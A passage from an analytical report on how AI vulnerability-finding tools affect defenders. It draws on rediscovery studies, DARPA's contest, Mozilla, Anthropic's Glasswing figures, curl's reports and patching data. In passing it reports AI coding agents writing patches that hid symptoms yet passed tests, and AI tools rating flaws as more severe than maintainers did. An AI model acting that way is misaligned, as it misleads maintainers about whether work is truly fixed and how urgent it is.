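They attribute part of the disagreement to ICAT, which might not list all the older versions a flaw affected, making some flaws look younger than they were. But Rescorla knew about this error and argued that it would exaggerate depletion, so it doesn't explain well why he found none. The length of the record is a better explanation. In OpenBSD the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, and Rescorla had about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. But he had nearly seven on Windows NT 4.0, and reports showed no clear decline there either. The programs probably differed too, since few developers searched their own code as hard as OpenBSD's did. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for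 flaws, so a fall in reports could also mean that they were looking less.

More recently, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable, but that does not necessarily mean today's developers write more secure code. Together, these studies support the assumption that vulnerabilities are finite in old code that people keep searching, but the assumption is much weaker for programs that change quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves said that automated tools would decisively favor defense only if defenders found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

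### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If the two sides search independently, defenders also find a share d of the flaws that attackers find. Studies of rediscovery measure something close to this share, and two from 2017 produced quite different numbers.

Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits from 2002 to 2016 in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of such a stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of the exploits survived for a decade or more and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. It also reported that severe flaws did not tend to get fixed sooner than minor ones.

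Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied how often people rediscovered flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. Their revised version put the rate at 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The first version, based on more than 4,300 flaws, had put it at 15% to 20% within a year, according to Sophos's Naked Security blog. Later that month Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the first version.

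The choice of flaws probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. RAND studied flaws that somebody had already turned into exploits and kept secret, so few of them were easy to find. Chrome and Android attract many researchers, some of whom are paid for what they report. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in these two programs came within a month of the original flaw's disclosure. One likely reason is that researchers were trying the same new technique or looking at the same new code.

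The studies also measured different things. Ablon's slides on the RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, define a collision as a flaw that others independently discovered and disclosed. If a foreign intelligence service found one of RAND's flaws and kept it secret, that flaw would not count, so the true overlap between secret stockpiles could be higher than 5.7% a year. Rescorla's 22% is a ceiling derived from a curve, not a count of flaws that two people found. Ozment and Schechter measured depletion and gave no rediscovery rate.

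These numbers can't show whether the two sides search independently, because nobody knows how many flaws a program has in total. Thor Lancelot Simon challenged Rescorla on a mailing list in 2004, saying that in his experience people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. RAND's figures weakly support Simon. If every flaw had the same 5.7% chance of discovery each year, outsiders would have found about 56% of them after 14 years, but they found only 40%. Some flaws are apparently harder for everyone to find, which would make the two sides overlap more on the easy ones.

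Defenders benefit when both sides find the same flaws. In the invented program, if each side finds 50% of the flaws, they will have 25 in common by chance, leaving 25 that only attackers know of. If they have 40 in common instead, that number falls to 10. Defenders held at 10% benefit much less. Even if attackers know of everything these defenders find, attackers still have 40 flaws to themselves, compared with 45 by chance. So the more alike the two sides' searches are, the more defenders lose from a restriction that only they obey. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, which could offset the attackers' early advantage. But attackers can deliberately look where defenders don't. Golden Gate Institute points to custom-built and niche products, whose makers have less money for security.

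If defenders' searches overlapped with attackers' only as often as the 2017 studies suggest, and the searches were independent, defenders were finding roughly 6% to 22% of the relevant flaws, mostly over about a year. At rates that low, equal improvement helps attackers. AI may have changed both sides' rates since then, but there is little evidence on overlap. According to a Hacker News post that appears to quote OpenAI, the company's Codex Security tool independently identified vulnerable patterns matching four of six flaws that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed in 2026. Two-thirds is far above any rate from 2017, but the claim is second-hand and covers six flaws in one program. A stronger test would take zero-days that attackers had used and count how many a defender's AI tool could find without being told where to look.

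## What have defenders gained from AI that finds vulnerabilities?

There is little evidence on whether defenders' AI tools find the flaws that attackers would use, but a good deal on how many flaws they find. The totals range from one confirmed flaw to 37,966 suspected ones, and much of the difference comes from counting at different stages. An AI system first flags code as unsafe. Someone then has to confirm that the defect exists, that an outsider could misuse it and that the misuse would matter, and someone has to write a fix. A company that sells the AI can publish the number of suspected flaws on the day of the scan, but the program's maintainers may need weeks to establish how many are confirmed or fixed.

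### A contest with a known number of flaws

In most software nobody knows how many flaws remain, so nobody can count the ones a tool misses. Misses could be counted in the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge because the organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including the network analyzer Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that language models couldn't recall the answers from their training data. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final, where their systems searched for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a fix, and lost points for inaccurate submissions. Some of these researchers had competed in the contest or helped to run it.

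Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 77% and 61% quoted earlier are also combined results for all seven systems, but they come from DARPA's first count, which assumed 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C, and produced patches for 11 of them. Maintainers had meanwhile found and fixed one of the 18 themselves. DARPA's announcement does not give the severity of the real flaws.

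DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and contrasted this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, even a correct verdict on whether an existing alert was genuine, so one flaw could account for several tasks. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws they found, planted and real, patches included. That figure is inflated because seven systems were hunting for the same flaws, but it leaves out the two years of engineering that went into building them.

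Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of this needed AI. They ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C code, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, so a much older kind of tool could have found about 32 of the 54 flaws in DARPA's count. The test favored the fuzzer in two ways. The researchers ran it only on entry points that they knew led to a planted flaw, and the organizers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to see how well the systems could fix them. Real programs of this kind have often been fuzzed for years, so their remaining flaws are probably harder for a fuzzer to find than the planted ones were.

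Fifteen of the 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed were in challenges that gave the systems a recent code change to review. This is encouraging for defenders, because a flaw they catch in a change before release never reaches users.

AI was less reliable at fixing flaws than at finding them. The researchers gave two AI coding agents, both running an Anthropic model from February 2025, an input that triggered each planted flaw and asked for a patch. The agents produced 110 patches that stopped the crash and passed the program's own tests, but two reviewers judged 46 of them to be wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the error that caused it. One patch to an image library changed the colors at the edges of pictures. The review took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per patch if a week has 40 hours. The contest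 systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, so checking a patch took about as long as writing one. The winning team's patches were right 84% of the time, and another finalist's were right 23% of the time. Newer models may do better, but people still have to read their patches to check whether they are right.

Engineering mattered as much as AI. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only basic techniques but kept running would have placed in the top three. After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 products. If DARPA paid the full amount, it spent about $17,000 per vulnerability.

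### Firefox

Mozilla's vulnerability counts deserve more trust than those of a company selling a model, because Mozilla knows the Firefox code and has to fix whatever its tools find. Its first experiments, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false reports to be worth expanding. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the later improvement partly to better models and partly to the harness, the software around the model. The harness starts many copies of the model on separate virtual machines and gives each one a file to search. The model has to write and run a test that triggers the suspected flaw, which filters out most speculation before a person sees it.

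Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* (2026). Mozilla then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic was withholding from general release, and in April 2026 fixed 271 bugs the model had found.

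Of these 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Before Mozilla published that breakdown, SecurityWeek had inferred that many were minor, because the official advisory credited Claude with only three entries in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Those three entries were for bugs that Anthropic had reported months earlier. Mozilla had filed the 271 in group entries, together with other bugs that its own staff had found.

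"High" in Mozilla's scheme means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash the flaw produces. It generally doesn't build an exploit to test the flaw, because it prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more flaws. An attacker would usually need to chain several flaws, because Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges. Mozilla's logs contain many failed attempts by the models to escape the sandbox by a route that its engineers had already closed with a single change to the browser's design, which resolved years of bug reports at once.

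During 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. About 308 of these came from Mythos Preview (the 271 and roughly a third of another 111 that Mozilla's staff found). Other models accounted for about 37, older methods such as fuzzing for another 37, and outside reporters for 41. The older methods and outside reports together produced 78, far more than the total for a normal month in 2025, but Mozilla mentions a sharp rise in outside reports, many of which presumably involved AI too. Some of the increase is a one-time gain from clearing a backlog, which included flaws that were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla doesn't think it has cleared the backlog yet.

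More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. It hasn't published the cost of running the models or the share of reports its staff rejected, so 271 is a firm count of bugs worth fixing, but it doesn't show how much it cost to find them.

### Project Glasswing's numbers

Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Outsiders cannot check that total. Anthropic gives the most detail about the internet company Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team thought the share of false reports was lower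 than with human testers, but Anthropic gives no figure for it.

More is known about the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, because Anthropic publishes a running tally. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Anthropic's scans of open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
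|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The first May figure is from the Glasswing update and covers Mythos Preview alone, while the November figure includes Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis Claude produced, before anyone has looked at it. By November, security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real.

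The 94.2% is generous because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is normally out of reach. Anthropic also prioritizes the candidates that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Nearly two-thirds of the reports, 3,225 of 5,087, went directly to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that.

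The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, from 6% to 12%. It is still low, only partly because maintainers have had little time to work on the newest reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the first 1,596 reports, about 60% of those reports would have had no known fix more than five months later, though Anthropic may have withdrawn some of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. It also reported in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. These figures don't show whether users installed the patches.

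Some outsiders, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, doubted the numbers. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost nothing had been patched, found something "fishy" in the data and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic offers a partial check. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, and it releases the details once the time allowed for a fix has run out. Anyone can then confirm that the details match the hash. A match shows that Anthropic didn't write up the finding after publishing the hash, but the hash alone doesn't show whether the finding is worthless.

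The most thorough outside check is *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. About five months into the project, he counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger where Anthropic lists its hashes, but Anthropic reported 421 in its summary, and he could not reconcile the two. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger showed as fixed. Garrity took the withdrawals as a reason to doubt the true-positive rate, which then stood at 91.4%. His suspicion is fair but unproven, since a company can withdraw a finding for reasons other than its being false.

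His comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In May, security firms had confirmed the rating for 62.4% of the candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. By either measure, the people reviewing the flaws judged many of them less serious than Claude did, so a maintainer who sorts a queue by Claude's ratings will do some of the work in the wrong order.

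### The view from curl

Daniel Stenberg has documented more fully than any other maintainer what it is like to receive AI-assisted vulnerability reports. He leads the development of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. A small team maintains curl, which he estimates has some thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles.

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that he would immediately ban anyone who sent curl "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless reports written by a chatbot. He added that the project had yet to receive a single valid report made with AI's help (quoted in Willison, 2025). Curl's bug bounty made sending such reports more tempting by offering a cash reward. Over seven years it had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries, according to the security company AISLE. The project ended the bounty on 1 February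 2026, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

By then some AI tools were already useful to the project. In a May 2026 post, Stenberg credits three of them (AISLE's, ZeroPath's and OpenAI's Codex Security) with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and with "probably a dozen or more" published vulnerabilities. AISLE claims five of those vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't break down the rest by tool, so his numbers don't show how well OpenAI's tool did on its own.

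The reports from strangers improved as well, from about March 2026. Stenberg (2026) calls the new situation "high quality chaos". By May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post of his quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of his posts, puts the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15% to 16%. In autumn he wrote that worthless reports had practically disappeared. Every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. They were far too long, but they often came with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be the hard part of a reporter's job.

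Even "high quality" reports can contain few real vulnerabilities, as two batches from Anthropic's tools show. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for the project and sent a report with five vulnerabilities marked as confirmed. After several hours of work, the team agreed with one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behavior that curl's documentation already explains. At the end of October the project signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software, and on 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last one had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

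Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94% that Anthropic reports across all projects, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The gap between 91% and 11% is mostly a disagreement over what to call a vulnerability, which the maintainers have to settle by hand each time. Curl may also be an extreme case, because few programs have had as much testing and the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports the team received were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% in this batch.

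By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 under its strict standard, as many as the bounty had rewarded in seven years. All but one were low or medium severity. The project thought the one high-severity flaw, its first since 2023, was serious enough to bring its October release forward by a few weeks.

The discoveries have added to the maintainers' work. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than he ever had and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, and has kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, and he sees no way around it. Curl's users therefore lose some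 of the benefit of the extra discoveries, because there were too few people to handle them all in private.

### Would the flaws have come to light anyway?

A confirmed flaw is evidence that the code was unsafe. How much a particular AI tool contributed depends on who else would have found the flaw, and when.

Older automated tools would have missed many of them. Stenberg estimates that only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented. Fuzzers are best at catching these mistakes because they tend to crash the program. The other 67 are mostly errors of another kind, which he finds AI tools good at catching. The tools can detect when a comment doesn't match the code, and can check curl against the rules of the internet protocols it is meant to follow. They can also examine versions of curl for computers on which the team can't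 run its usual analyzers. He has not yet seen an AI report a new type of flaw, only new examples of familiar types.

SecurityWeek quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. But some of the bugs AI found had existed for 15 or 20 years without an elite researcher finding them. There are few elite researchers, and a model can search every file.

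If one AI tool doesn't find a flaw, the most likely finder is now another AI tool. When curl signed up for Anthropic's scans, Stenberg thought that other people with capable tools would otherwise find the same problems and report them separately. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger for which the maintainers had released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw to them. VulnCheck describes one case in which AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. This will happen more often if Anthropic's queue of unreported findings grows.

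Deciding whether to restrict a model requires knowing how much it finds that available models don't, and the evidence on this is split. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than the tools he already had, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing. But it scanned curl after those tools had found the easier bugs, someone else ran the scan, and he acknowledges that this is one program. Mozilla found 271 bugs with Mythos Preview after finding 22 with Opus 4.6, but it had improved its harness in the meantime, and the earlier run lasted only two weeks. A fair test would run both models on the same code, with the same harness and budget, and have the maintainers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that AI has helped defenders find many real flaws, but it is uncertain what share of them is due to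 the most restricted models.

None of these counts shows how many attacks defenders prevented. Fixing a flaw stops an attack only if somebody would have found the flaw, built a working exploit and used it on a system that had received the fix. Stenberg thinks many recent curl reports have little practical relevance because they depend on combinations of options that hardly anyone would use. Anthropic's update gives a dollar figure for only one averted loss, and that case did not involve finding flaws. Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

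Curl accepted no vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, which is the closest thing to a test of how much the reports help users. None of the project's paying customers objected, and no company bought a support contract out of worry. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts, wrote afterwards that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but that he would be surprised if they had. The report of the high-severity flaw arrived after the pause ended. If the flaw was already in the code in July, an attacker who found it then had some extra weeks to use it, and it would be hard for anyone to tell whether one did.

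## Do fixes reach vulnerable systems before attackers do?

A software fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. Before they can install it, someone has to confirm the vulnerability report, write and test the fix, and release it. Attackers can exploit the flaw during any of these steps, and the release itself makes that easier.

### Where the time goes

Maintainers first confirm that a reported flaw is real and decide how urgent it is, a step called triage. They then write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Companies with paid security staff usually manage this in time. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone cite Project Zero's claim that makers met the deadline for 96.9% of the flaws, sometimes with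 an extension. Volunteers are slower, and in November Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

When releasing a fix, the software's maker usually adds an entry to the CVE catalog with a short description and a list of affected versions. Every organization that uses the software then has to work out whether it runs one of those versions, whether it uses the faulty part, and how fast to act. Many get help from the National Vulnerability Database, run by the American standards agency NIST, whose staff add severity scores and product lists to CVE entries. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it could no longer do this for every entry. Its staff had completed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and were still falling behind.

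The number of CVE entries has since more than doubled, from 48,150 in all of 2025 to 97,664 between January and 14 November 2026, according to counts from the tracking site CVE.ICU reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). At its 2025 pace, NIST would have completed fewer than half of the 2026 entries. For the rest, each company's staff have to rely on what the submitter wrote or do the sorting themselves.

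Verizon's annual breach report tracks how organizations fix flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have used. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in the year to October 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

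*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detection to repair. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. The median probably measures how long a typical device takes to repair, rather than how long it takes to fix a flaw on every device. If a flaw affects 100 laptops, and staff update half of them within nine days but reach the last one on day 43, the median is nine days but the flaw takes 43 days to fix completely. Until then, an intruder can use any laptop that staff haven't updated.

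In the Qualys records, 35% of cases (one flaw on one machine) were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. Abbasi concludes that defenders are working as hard as ever but can't keep up with the number of cases, which rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. His figures also imply some progress, because about 45% of cases were still open after four weeks at the start of that period. Some of the growth in cases may have come from CISA listing more flaws or Qualys scanning more machines. Qualys also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells tools for finding and fixing flaws. All of these records end in 2025, before the number of published flaws doubled.

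### How a fix gives the flaw away

In the invented image library, anyone who compares the old and new code can see that a file with an absurd size used to be dangerous. With commercial software, an attacker has to compare compiled files, which takes more skill. Software makers usually leave demonstrations of the flaw out of their announcements, partly to slow attackers down.

Murphy and Stone think patching used to work fairly well, since many attacks began only after a researcher had published a working demonstration. In 2017 Microsoft fixed the flaw behind WannaCry, malware that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, about a month before a demonstration became public and two months before the attack. AI could remove much of the delay between a fix and an attack. One researcher had GPT-4 study the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and write a demonstration. One of the two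 authors needed only hours to exploit several serious flaws with Claude Sonnet 3.5, using their published descriptions and the programs' change histories. Both people were security specialists, so these examples don't show what a beginner could do.

AI agents have had mixed results in tests of exploiting known flaws. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that an early GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of public flaws, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and ran the best three on 80 known web flaws. They did well when the flaw was in a simple library but consistently failed when it was in a service with several components and a login. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in about half of its attempts on recent Chrome flaws suggests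 that newer models are much stronger. But an attacker whose exploit works on a test machine must still find a victim who hasn't updated and get past that victim's other defenses.

The amount of exploit code is a poor measure of the danger. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before. It linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading.

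A fix can also draw attention to similar flaws in the same software. In July 2025 Microsoft patched its file-sharing product SharePoint, and within days Chinese state hackers were attacking customers through a closely related flaw that the patch had not fixed, so installing it promptly would not have stopped them.

When defenders use AI to find a flaw, they can start a race between patching and attack. An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven. A customer that took the median 43 days to install the fix would have been exposed to all six groups.

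### How soon attackers arrive

Published estimates of the time from disclosure to attack differ by months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), based on work by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before disclosure on average. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

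The mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 90 days before its fix, another 10 days before, and three others 5, 20 and 40 days after. The mean is minus seven days, although three of the five attacks came after the fix. Zero-days exploited long before their fixes can lower the mean a lot. Garrity's median is less sensitive to them, but it can fall without any attacker working faster if fewer of the newly exploited flaws are years old.

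His other figures suggest that attackers had not sped up much by June. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. But Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws from January to August, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Most of the growth seems to have come from n-days, and Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" AI tools are the reason.

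The number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number exploited. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had already used one. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general, although Google judged AI-found flaws more serious on average.

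Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. By mid-November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 to its catalog for the year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). CISA had confirmed 283 so far in 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoy machines in the first half of the year, and CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws.

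| Dataset | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's breach report | How long organizations take to fix flaws on CISA's list | Flaws missing from the list, and everything after October 2025 |
| Mandiant's investigations | Intrusions its staff worked on in 2025 | Victims who never noticed, or who hired someone else |
| CISA's list | Flaws it has confirmed in attacks | Many flaws that other trackers have seen attackers use |
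| VulnCheck's catalog | Flaws with public evidence of use by attackers | How many victims each flaw had |
| Google's counts | Flaws its analysts saw attackers use | Attacks its analysts didn't see, and flaws that cloud companies repair without publishing |

Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. If Garrity's 80-day median holds, half of the October flaws that attackers will eventually exploit would still have been unexploited in late December. The gap between publication and exploitation will probably narrow as that evidence comes in, but nobody can yet tell by how much.

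### Organizations that can't keep up

Murphy and Stone divide organizations into two groups. Leading-edge companies such as Google employ large security teams and change their systems quickly when the threat changes. Trailing-edge organizations run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. They cite a British government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

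Murphy and Stone think these organizations have survived mainly because attackers were short of skilled people. Breaking into a small company takes hours of expert work, and attackers could earn more by spending those hours on a bigger victim. Many managers therefore spent little on security, which may have been sensible. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove the protection that this shortage gave by doing much of the expert work, letting less skilled people attack, and making culprits harder to identify. Attackers will also need less time to turn a published flaw into an exploit.

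The same AI can leave one company safe and hurt another, depending on how quickly each installs fixes. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to build a working exploit after a flaw is published from 60 days to five. A company that installs fixes within three days is safe either way. A company that takes 43 days used to finish 17 days before the attackers were ready, and is now exposed for 38 days. If well-resourced companies also use AI to find more flaws in shared software, the slow company has more fixes to install, and attackers can read about the flaws it hasn't yet fixed.

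Money alone doesn't get every system patched. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and patched it within days, but its staff missed one old web application. Attackers entered through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July. Internal auditors had told the company years earlier to build an accurate inventory of its systems.

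Murphy and Stone's argument has two weak points. First, they expect a sharp rise in attacks, but the catalogs can't show whether one is happening because they count each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one clinic or 10,000. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and it traced the vast majority of intrusions to human and systemic failures. That fits the paper's account of trailing-edge organizations, but it doesn't show that AI has made their position worse yet. Second, the line between these organizations and better-protected ones is blurry, because a small firm that rents its email and storage from Google gets much of Google's security. The firm is still exposed through software it has to update itself.

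### Equipment that will never get a fix

Many devices depend on their manufacturer for security fixes. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders steal sensitive data. Owners of web servers could install the fix quickly. Murphy and Stone write that users of industrial control systems had to wait for the manufacturer to add the new version to its own software, test it and release an update. That took weeks, and if the manufacturer had gone out of business, the update never came.

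A more recent case is the XWEB EVO, a Copeland-brand refrigeration controller that supermarkets use to run all the cooling in a store. Copeland stopped issuing fixes for it in March 2026, according to Clubic. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, and attackers now exploit two of them, one of which gives full control without a password. VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attempt an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the American database. French investigators also found controllers of this make among the equipment compromised in a sabotage campaign against the refrigerators of some 700 supermarkets. France blames the campaign on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck saw no link between it and the attackers on its decoys.

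Millions of ordinary computers are in a similar position. NDTV reports that Windows 10 accounted for about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktops in India in September. Microsoft now sends Windows 10 fixes only to users who join an extended update program. About one in five Android devices in India runs a version that no longer gets Google's critical system fixes.

A fix applied after a break-in may also fail to remove the intruder. Kutscher describes espionage groups that install hidden software on routers and other devices at the edge of a network, where security tools seldom run. The software routinely survives reboots and standard cleanups, and some of these intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days.

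### AI that writes and installs fixes

Google and Meta have both used language models to repair flaws that their fuzzers found. The best evidence on whether AI patches are correct is still the test on flaws planted for DARPA's contest, where about 42% of the AI patches that looked finished were wrong. If a maintainer publishes a wrong patch, attackers can use it to locate the flaw, which is still open.

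Even perfect patches would remove only part of the delay. Murphy and Stone argue that writing a fix isn't the bottleneck for most systems, because so many attacks succeed long after the fix exists. They see more promise in AI that keeps an inventory of a company's machines and checks whether each new flaw affects them. Such a tool might have found Equifax's forgotten application. It might also show staff that they can ignore a flaw in a feature they have switched off. But the tool has to fit each company's mix of systems, and the organizations that need it most have the fewest people to set it up.

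Abbasi also wants AI to handle installation, and proposes automated systems that confirm which machines are at risk and repair them without waiting for a person's approval. His post gives no figures on how often such a system would break something. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told analysts in November that patches and configuration changes had partly caused a series of recent outages at large companies. A hospital may fear an outage from an untested infusion pump update more than an intruder. For now, automatic installation is easiest to justify where a mistake would do little harm and staff can quickly restore the old version.

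### When faster discovery helps

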